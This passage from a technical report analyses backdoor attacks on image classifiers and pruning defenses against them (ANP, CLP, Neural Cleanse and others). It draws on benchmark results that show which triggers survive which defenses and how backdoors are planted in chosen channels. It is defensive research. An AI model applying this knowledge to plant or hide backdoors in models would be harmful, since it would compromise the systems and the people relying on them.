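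Robust accuracy needs a baseline too, because some triggers make images hard to recognize even without a backdoor. At 1% poisoning, the label-consistent attack hardly worked in DenseNet-161. The network classified 5.31% of triggered images as the target class (ASR) and 56.19% correctly (robust accuracy), though its clean accuracy was 86.56%. For the same attack at 5% poisoning, PreAct-ResNet18 had an ASR of 5.06% and a robust accuracy of 53.84% after ANP. Both figures are close to those of DenseNet-161, which had no working backdoor, so the remaining 5% ASR is not evidence that ANP missed some of the channels.

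In the last row of the table, ANP changed nothing at 10% poisoning, as in most of the EfficientNet-B3 results. Because ANP can remove a backdoor at one poisoning rate and leave it untouched at another, the result in any single cell may not reflect a property of the architecture.

### Training without a single clean plane

Part of the change between 5% and 10% poisoning occurs because a clean-label attack at 10% alters every plane in the training set, so the network is never trained on an unmarked one. Clean accuracy in PreAct-ResNet18 fell from 93.29% to 84.59% for the label-consistent attack and from 93.64% to 84.48% for SIG. Misclassifying nearly all clean planes, which make up a tenth of the test set, would produce a drop of about this size.

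During retraining on clean images, the network then has to learn what an unmarked plane looks like. Retraining raised clean accuracy to about 91% for both attacks and cut their attack success rates (ASR) from over 98% to 11.34% and 2.37%. At 5% poisoning, the same retraining left both ASRs above 96%.

Wu and colleagues give a more general explanation. With 5% poisoning, their label-consistent network already classified 99% of the retraining images correctly, so retraining hardly changed the average activations of its channels. With 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and the activations changed much more. The missing planes can account for most of that gap in accuracy, but they can't explain why IAB's ASR after retraining also fell, from 89.34% to 1.72%, since that attack doesn't confine its poisoned images to the target class.

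The drop in accuracy also supports the earlier guess that Zheng and colleagues counted the poisoning rate differently for their label-consistent attack, since none of their CIFAR-10 networks showed a drop of this size.

### Two channel counts for SIG

For SIG in PreAct-ResNet18, Wu and colleagues report that ANP removed 328 channels at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%. The ASR fell to 0.21% and 0.01%, respectively. Both counts are upper limits on the number of channels that had to be removed.

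They use the two counts to explain why ANP works better against heavy poisoning, but the counts don't show that the backdoor occupied more channels under heavy poisoning. ANP may have marked more harmless channels as fragile in a network trained without any clean plane images.

The triggered images still formed a separate cluster in a plot of the network's internal representations after ANP removed 328 channels, but not after it removed 466. So the network with 328 channels removed apparently still detected the stripes but no longer connected them to the target class. This fits the distinction between the channels that detect a trigger and the possibly much smaller set that the backdoor needs. However, striped images might also cluster together in a clean network.

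Even the share that 328 represents depends on which channels are counted. PreAct-ResNet18 in its usual layout has 4,800 convolutional channels, so the share is 6.8%. However, ANP masks normalization channels. These match the convolutional channels one for one in most networks, but PreAct-ResNet18 has only 3,392 normalization channels, which raises the share to 9.7%.

The difference is far larger in DenseNet-161. Each layer applies its own normalization to all the maps it receives from earlier layers, so one map can pass through dozens of normalization channels. The standard design has 20,448 convolutional channels and 109,968 normalization channels. Masking one normalization channel stops a single later layer from using a map, while pruning the filter that produces the map removes it for every later layer. If ANP had to mask 100 units in DenseNet-161, a defender who pruned filters might need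 to remove only a few.

### How Wu and colleagues explain architecture

The 2022 analysis of architecture is mostly descriptive. Wu and colleagues observe that PreAct-ResNet18 is easy to backdoor, while several attacks fail in EfficientNet-B3. They find that most defenses other than ANP fail in PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19, plain retraining works best in MobileNetV3-Large, and ANP and Neural Cleanse usually work in DenseNet-161. They conclude that the same method can behave very differently across networks and call for more study of why.

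Their exception for ANP can apply only to PreAct-ResNet18, because they did not run ANP on VGG-19. Wu and Wang, who proposed ANP, had advised them that it doesn't suit networks without batch normalization. The empty column in the grid therefore doesn't contradict Wu and Wang's own success with VGG-19.

The second edition of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes 20 attacks and 32 defenses. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses on four networks: PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalization, ConvNeXt-tiny (a newer convolutional design) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). They completed 11,492 evaluations, about three quarters of the 15,360 needed to cover every combination of these attacks, defenses and networks with five poisoning rates and four datasets.

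The networks' accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 are much closer here than in the earlier grid, which removes that grid's worst confound. They are 93.65% for PreAct-ResNet18, 92.09% for VGG-19, 92.4% for ConvNeXt-tiny and 96.56% for ViT-B/16.

Wu and colleagues compared the three convolutional networks and found that Blended worked about equally well in all of them, while BadNets worked especially well in VGG-19. SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, whose triggers vary between images, generally did worse in VGG-19 than in the other two. To explain this, they introduced the backdoor activation ratio. For each channel, they take the k images that activate it most from a set that is half clean and half triggered, and compute the share that are triggered. A layer's score is the highest share among its channels.

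Networks and attacks with high scores also had high ASRs. Scores in VGG-19 varied widely and were sometimes very low even in late layers, while those in the two networks with residual connections were more stable. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's signal, but call the analysis preliminary.

The measure can't show how many channels carry the backdoor, because a layer with one channel that responds only to triggered images gets the same maximum score of 1 as a layer with 500 such channels. Wide layers also score higher by chance. If k were 20 and a layer had 512 independent channels unrelated to the trigger, the best of them would typically have 16 or 17 triggered images among its top 20, a score of at least 0.8.

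The 2022 results also weaken the explanation based on residual connections. At 1% poisoning, the rate used for the activation ratios, SSBA reached an ASR of 73.44% in PreAct-ResNet18 and only 10.97% in VGG-19. But it also reached 9.71% in MobileNetV3-Large and 4.49% in EfficientNet-B3, which both have residual connections, and 6.56% in DenseNet-161, which has an even larger number of direct links between layers. Shortcuts alone are therefore not enough for SSBA to succeed at this rate. A low activation ratio in VGG-19 may also result from the attack failing, whatever the cause.

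In a part of the 2024 analysis that bears more directly on concentration, Wu and colleagues measured how sharply a PreAct-ResNet18's loss on triggered images rises when its weights change slightly. It rose steeply for BadNets and for the three sample-specific or warping attacks, and gently for SIG. They suggest that BadNets may run along a strongly activated path with large Lipschitz scores in some layers. That would suit CLP, which looks for such scores. However, a steep rise in loss alone doesn't show that a backdoor is concentrated, because it could come from a few highly sensitive channels or from many moderately sensitive ones.

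### Pruning rules in the 2024 edition

The second edition adds CLP, EP, BNP and RNP to the benchmark's code. In PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, ASR after CLP mostly rose with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning involves more channels in the backdoor, so CLP can't prune most of them without harming clean accuracy. They argue that heavier poisoning also makes the channels easier for ANP to find. Both explanations could be true, since CLP and ANP select channels by different criteria, but neither is based on a count of the channels that a backdoor needs.

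EP and BNP gave mixed results that depended on the attack and the poisoning rate. Both rules rely on the difference between clean and triggered activations, which Wu and colleagues suggest varies with the trigger and the poisoning rate. This variation is probably also why Refool was harder for EP and BNP to remove at low poisoning rates. The pruning setting strongly affected ASR and clean accuracy for ANP, CLP and EP, so comparing networks at one default setting can favor those it happens to suit.

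According to Wu and colleagues, ANP, EP and BNP all need information from batch normalization. Of the four networks in the second edition, only PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19 use batch normalization. ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 use a different kind of normalization, so adding these two modern architectures does not widen the comparison for these three rules.

The second edition makes it possible to count channels because its website offers the trained networks for download, sorted by dataset, architecture, attack, defense and poisoning rate, together with the poisoned training and test images. Comparing a network before and after ANP, CLP, EP or BNP should reveal which channels the defense set to zero. If the defense removed the backdoor, the number of those channels would be an upper limit on how many must be zeroed to remove it.

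Getting a removal count would also require pruning the undefended network channel by channel and testing it on the downloaded triggered images. The benchmark's code already computes each channel's Lipschitz constant and its TAC, which uses the trigger itself, so the channel rankings could include both. PreAct-ResNet18 and the normalized VGG-19 would be a good pair to start with, because they have similar clean accuracy and all of these ranking rules suit them.

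## Checking the counts against networks with known infected neurons

Training on poisoned images can change every weight in a network, so nobody knows which channels carry the resulting backdoor. ANP had to prune 27 channels to remove the noise-blend backdoor, while EP had to prune two. EP's count is the tighter upper limit on how many channels carry the backdoor, but there was no list of the true channels to check either set against.

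Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, selected channels in clean networks and planted backdoors in them, so they knew which channels were infected. They then tested how well six ranking rules found those channels.

### Planting a backdoor of known size

They started with clean VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. In each layer, they ranked the channels by how much they contributed to the output on clean images of the target class, and divided the ranking into consecutive groups. Each planted set combines the corresponding group from every layer.

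The sets come in four sizes. The totals below are for VGG-16, which has 4,224 channels.

| Size | Share of each layer | Channels in VGG-16 | Sets per network and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One or two channels | 13 to 26 | 20 |
| Small | 5% | about 211 | 20 |
| Middle | 10% | about 422 | 10 |
| Large | 20% | about 845 | 5 |

Xiao and colleagues used four attacks to plant backdoors. For BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN, they retrained only the chosen channels and the final classification layer on poisoned data. For the fourth, SRA, they trained a separate small network to detect the trigger, replaced the chosen channels with it, and cut its connections to the other channels.

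To check that the backdoor depended on the planted channels, BDefects4NN set those channels' outputs to zero and kept a network only if its attack success rate (ASR) fell by more than 50 percentage points. Of 2,640 candidates, 1,654 passed. Each network comes with a list of its infected neurons and a file of their contributions to the backdoor, according to the paper's *Database Organization*.

### How well the rules find the planted channels

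Xiao and colleagues set the number of channels that each rule flagged in a layer, so their test measures only how well the rules rank channels. A real defender would also have to choose that number.

They scored each rule by the overlap between the planted and flagged sets:

score = (share of the backdoor's contribution found) × (number planted) / (number planted, flagged or both)

Suppose a rule flags ten channels and five of them are among the ten planted ones. Together, the two sets contain 15 different channels. If all planted channels contribute equally, the score is 0.5 × 10/15, or 33%. If the five found channels account for 80% of the contribution, the score is 0.8 × 10/15, or 53%.

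Random flagging scores higher when the planted and flagged sets are larger. If a share p of the channels in each layer is planted and a rule flags the same share at random, it finds a share p of the planted channels and scores about p/(2 − p). The table shows averages over the four networks on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Narrow | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% |
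| ANP | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| SLICER | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| deepmufl | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| FP | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Random choice in every layer | under 2% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

CLP finds narrow sets very well, but its score falls steeply as the sets grow. ANP never scores as high as CLP does on narrow sets, but its score hardly changes with set size. SLICER flags the channels that contribute least to clean predictions, and deepmufl scores channels by testing altered copies of the network. Both seem to improve on larger sets, but most of deepmufl's improvement would be expected by chance.

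Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and flags the channels that react most to it. Like FP, it ranked channels only in the last layer before the classifier, so neither could score 100%, even with a perfect ranking. Neural Cleanse scored 21% and 22% on narrow sets in the VGGs, much higher than on any larger sets.

The experiment also puts FP at a disadvantage. The planted sets range from the most to the least useful channels on clean images, so at the 5% size, only one set in 20 consists of the least useful ones. If backdoors learned through ordinary training tend to be in dormant channels, which is the assumption behind FP, it would do better on them. In this experiment, pruning the channels FP flagged, without retraining, lowered the ASR by only 4.06 percentage points on average.

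### What the labels mark

The labels identify the channels where Xiao and colleagues planted the backdoor, but the backdoor may not need all of them. Their pruning results at the 5% size show the difference between planted and necessary channels. In the table, "exact set" means pruning exactly the planted channels, and all figures are drops in percentage points.

| Network | Exact set: ASR | Exact set: clean accuracy | ANP: ASR | ANP: clean accuracy |
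|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 86.46 | 12.16 | 97.34 | 3.29 |
| VGG-16 | 85.95 | 12.42 | 98.48 | 2.86 |
| ResNet-18 | 80.08 | 14.02 | 83.82 | 7.54 |
| ResNet-34 | 83.19 | 15.01 | 91.97 | 5.42 |

ANP flagged the same number of channels and scored below 50% at finding the planted ones, yet it removed more of the backdoor and did less damage in all four networks. Training may have put the backdoor in only some of the channels available to it, while the others kept their ordinary functions. ANP could then weaken the backdoor by pruning the channels important to it, while sparing channels the network needed for clean images. The retrained classification layer may also explain why pruning every planted channel didn't bring the ASR to zero.

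The gap between the number of infected channels and the number a defender has to remove is even larger for narrow sets in VGG-13. These sets have one or two channels in each of ten layers, or 10 to 20 in total. Neural Cleanse flagged only one or two channels, all in the last of these layers, but pruning them lowered the ASR by 84.81 points on average and clean accuracy by 0.83 points.

Xiao and colleagues explain that pruning interrupted the backdoor's signal, although most of the infected channels remained. When they retrained the flagged channels instead of pruning them, the ASR fell by only 1.57 points. Their explanation matches the chain described at the start of the report, where many channels carry a signal but removing one can stop it. A removal count of two therefore doesn't mean only two channels learned the trigger.

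### How a ranking rule can bias a comparison

Suppose one trigger infects 20 channels of VGG-16 and another infects 211. CLP finds nearly all of the first trigger's channels when it flags 20. When it flags 211 for the second trigger, its score of about 40% means it finds roughly 60% of the infected channels, if all contribute equally. CLP might then have to prune far more than 211 channels to remove the second backdoor, which would make the measured difference between the triggers larger than the real one. ANP's accuracy depends less on the number of infected channels, so it should distort the comparison less, although it may overstate both counts.

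The type of trigger also affects the ranking when the set size is fixed. Xiao and colleagues planted three more attacks in VGG-13: Invisible and DFST, which use stealthier triggers, and SIG, a clean-label attack. The scores below are for sets of 5%.

| Rule | Average of the first four attacks | Invisible | DFST | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 46.10% | 54.87% | 17.05% | 32.92% |
| CLP | 35.21% | 21.02% | 3.44% | 6.95% |

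On DFST, CLP scores barely above the 2.6% expected from random choice. It scores higher on SIG, but still only about a fifth of its average on the first four attacks, even though the planted sets are the same size. If an ordinary SIG backdoor behaved the same way, CLP would have to prune many more channels for SIG than for a patch, even if both backdoors occupied the same number of channels. The difference in scores almost disappears for narrow sets, where CLP scores 73% to 77% on all three additional attacks.

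Comparisons between networks have a similar problem. Xiao and colleagues report that the rules were on average 2.21 times as effective in the VGGs as in the ResNets, and suggest that shortcuts may hide the infected channels. That figure matches the average of the six rules' ratios, which Neural Cleanse's ratio of 5.4 raises considerably. The ratio is 1.32 for ANP and only 1.09 for CLP. Shortcuts therefore make little difference to CLP here, but ANP could overstate a ResNet's count relative to a VGG's.

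The rules also did worse in two networks that Xiao and colleagues tested only with BadNets. In MobileNetV2, CLP scored 42.42% on narrow sets but 7.23% on large ones, less than the 11.1% expected from random choice. In WideResNet-16-4, ANP scored 7.45% on narrow sets, while CLP scored 45.64%. A defender who used only ANP could easily have mistaken a narrow patch backdoor in WideResNet for a diffuse one.

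### How closely planted backdoors resemble learned ones

The planted backdoors work about as well as those from ordinary poisoning, with an average ASR 0.59% lower and clean accuracy 1.92% lower. Xiao and colleagues also compared a fully poisoned VGG-13 with its planted counterparts and found similar relative changes in the channels' reactions to the trigger and in their Lipschitz constants. This comparison covers only one network design and one attack.

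In BDefects4NN, the experimenters choose in advance how many channels the backdoor uses and which layers they are in, whereas training determines both in an ordinary poisoned network. They also freeze most of the network, so the results can't show how widely a patch or warp backdoor spreads when training can change every channel. Xiao and colleagues avoided fully poisoned networks because they expected redundancy to let many other channels learn the trigger too.

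The large (20%) planted sets are an especially poor model of the backdoors in the earlier comparisons because they leave the network much less accurate on clean images. VGG-16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 91.27% with a narrow set but 59.48% with a large one. An ordinary backdoored network classifies clean images almost as well as a clean network does.

The loss of clean accuracy from pruning suggests that the backdoors in Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests are closer to the narrow sets. CLP never lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.25 points in those tests. In the planted experiment, when CLP pruned as many channels as a narrow set contained, clean accuracy fell by less than one point and the ASR fell by 91 to 99. At the 5% size, clean accuracy fell by 14 to 22 points and the ASR by 72 to 84. The losses aren't fully comparable, because the planted experiment forced CLP to prune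 a fixed number of channels in every layer, while Zheng and colleagues used a threshold to determine which channels to prune.

### Ranking channels with the trigger itself

Another check is to rank channels using the real trigger, which avoids guessing where the backdoor is. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, ranked channels by TAC, the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added. For each of ten existing attacks, they found a TAC cutoff at which pruning left the attack success rate low and clean accuracy high.

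This supports the idea that the backdoor's most responsive channels can be separated from those needed for clean images, and the result doesn't depend on a defender's imperfect ranking. But a cutoff is a level of response, and the number of channels above it can differ between attacks, so a workable cutoff for all ten attacks doesn't mean that they all use the same number of channels.

Xu and Koffas also tested ordinary pruning defenses on ResNet-18 with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned. The table gives the ASR for the attacks most similar to those already discussed and for two harder ones, Narcissus and Adap-blend. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, and Adap-blend is a blended attack whose poisoned images don't all carry the target label.

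| Attack | Before | FP | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.71% | 1.06% | 49.02% | 13.82% |
| Blended | 100% | 99.99% | 0.33% | 0.54% | 57.98% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 4.60% | 0.49% | 2.12% | 3.17% |
| IAB | 97.10% | 1.22% | 0.71% | 0.74% | 0.42% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 93.57% | 24.43% | 0.38% | 33.60% |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 96.54% | 49.18% | 97.82% | 94.59% |
| Adap-blend | 99.67% | 95.50% | 67.73% | 99.62% | 1.56% |

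WaNet and IAB were the easiest of these to remove, although they should occupy the most channels if varying pixel patterns spread a backdoor more widely. Xu and Koffas suggest that an attack that barely changes the image needs more influential internal features to succeed, and that this influence makes the features easier to detect. The scores could equally reflect how well the rules rank the channels. CLP barely reduced Adap-blend's attack success. RNP made the attack fail, but also cut clean accuracy from 92.74% to 78.63%.

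The order changes with the dataset and network. On 200 ImageNet classes with InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional network, CLP left WaNet at 99.78% and IAB at 84.49%, compared with 64.86% for BadNets and 23.38% for Blended. On traffic signs with ResNet-18, it removed BadNets and Blended almost completely but left WaNet at 18.14% and IAB at 14.63%. The CIFAR-10 results alone would suggest that warped and sample-specific triggers are unusually concentrated, but the results on the other two datasets would suggest the opposite.

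An attacker who controls training can also spread a backdoor over more channels, so the trigger alone does not determine how many channels carry it.

### One direction can involve many channels

Karayalçin and colleagues looked for a direction in a network's internal values instead of a set of channels. They tested vision transformers, mostly ViT-B/16 networks from BackdoorBench and some DeiT-S and Swin-S networks, so their results are only indirect evidence about convolutional channels.

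If r is the trigger's average effect at one layer, scaled to length one, they replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the network's shared internal state with

W − r rᵀ W

so that the matrix could no longer write anything along r. In the 33 networks whose ASR was at least 90%, this reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Adding the direction to the values of clean images had the opposite effect and sent 93.7% of them to the target class.

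An average difference is always a single vector, so finding one is no surprise. The evidence for a single controlling direction is that removing it disables the backdoor in nearly every network. (The exception, a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, came up earlier.)

A backdoor can have a single direction and still use more than one channel. Suppose a clean image gives two channels the values (3, 1), and the trigger adds (6, 8), so the triggered image gives (9, 9). The backdoor's direction is then r = (0.6, 0.8). The next layer computes 0.6 times the first value plus 0.8 times the second, and outputs the target class if the result is above 5.

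| Treatment | Clean result | Triggered result | Backdoor works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 12.6 | Yes |
| First channel pruned | 0.8 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Second channel pruned | 1.8 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Both channels pruned | 0 | 0 | No |
| Direction removed | 0 | 0 | No |

The backdoor uses one direction but has a removal count of two. Removing the direction also does less damage than pruning both channels, because pruning erases the part of the clean image's contribution that is at right angles to the trigger. Removing the direction preserves that part and changes both the clean and the triggered values to (1.44, −1.08).

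The same can happen with 512 channels. If each contributes equally, a single direction has a component of about 0.044 along every one of them, and a defender may have to prune many before the signal becomes too weak. A single direction can involve any number of channels, so a high channel count doesn't imply many directions. It is safer to infer few directions from few affected channels, because if the trigger changes only k channels in a layer, those changes can span at most k directions at any one position in the image.

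### Where transformers gather the evidence

Karayalçin and colleagues then compared trigger types layer by layer. A ViT processes the image's tiles and an extra element, the class token, which gathers information from the tiles and supplies the final prediction. For fixed triggers such as BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN, adding the direction to all tiles and the class token at once produced a high ASR even in the earliest layers. For IAB, WaNet and BppAttack, the same intervention didn't reach the original ASR that early, probably because one fixed vector can't represent a pattern that changes with the image.

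With the class token alone, the direction had almost no effect in early layers, then became effective over two or three layers. The change came earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BppAttack than for the fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that the network can recognize these small distortions separately in each tile, while a fixed patch or picture requires detectors that depend on position. For SSBA, the change came around the fifth or sixth of the 12 layers on all three datasets.

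These results concern the depth at which a network combines the evidence, and don't establish how many units it uses at that depth. A convolutional network also has no class token in which to look for the same transition. Still, the results make it plausible that trigger type affects where a backdoor is easiest to interrupt, even if the number of channels at that point is the same.
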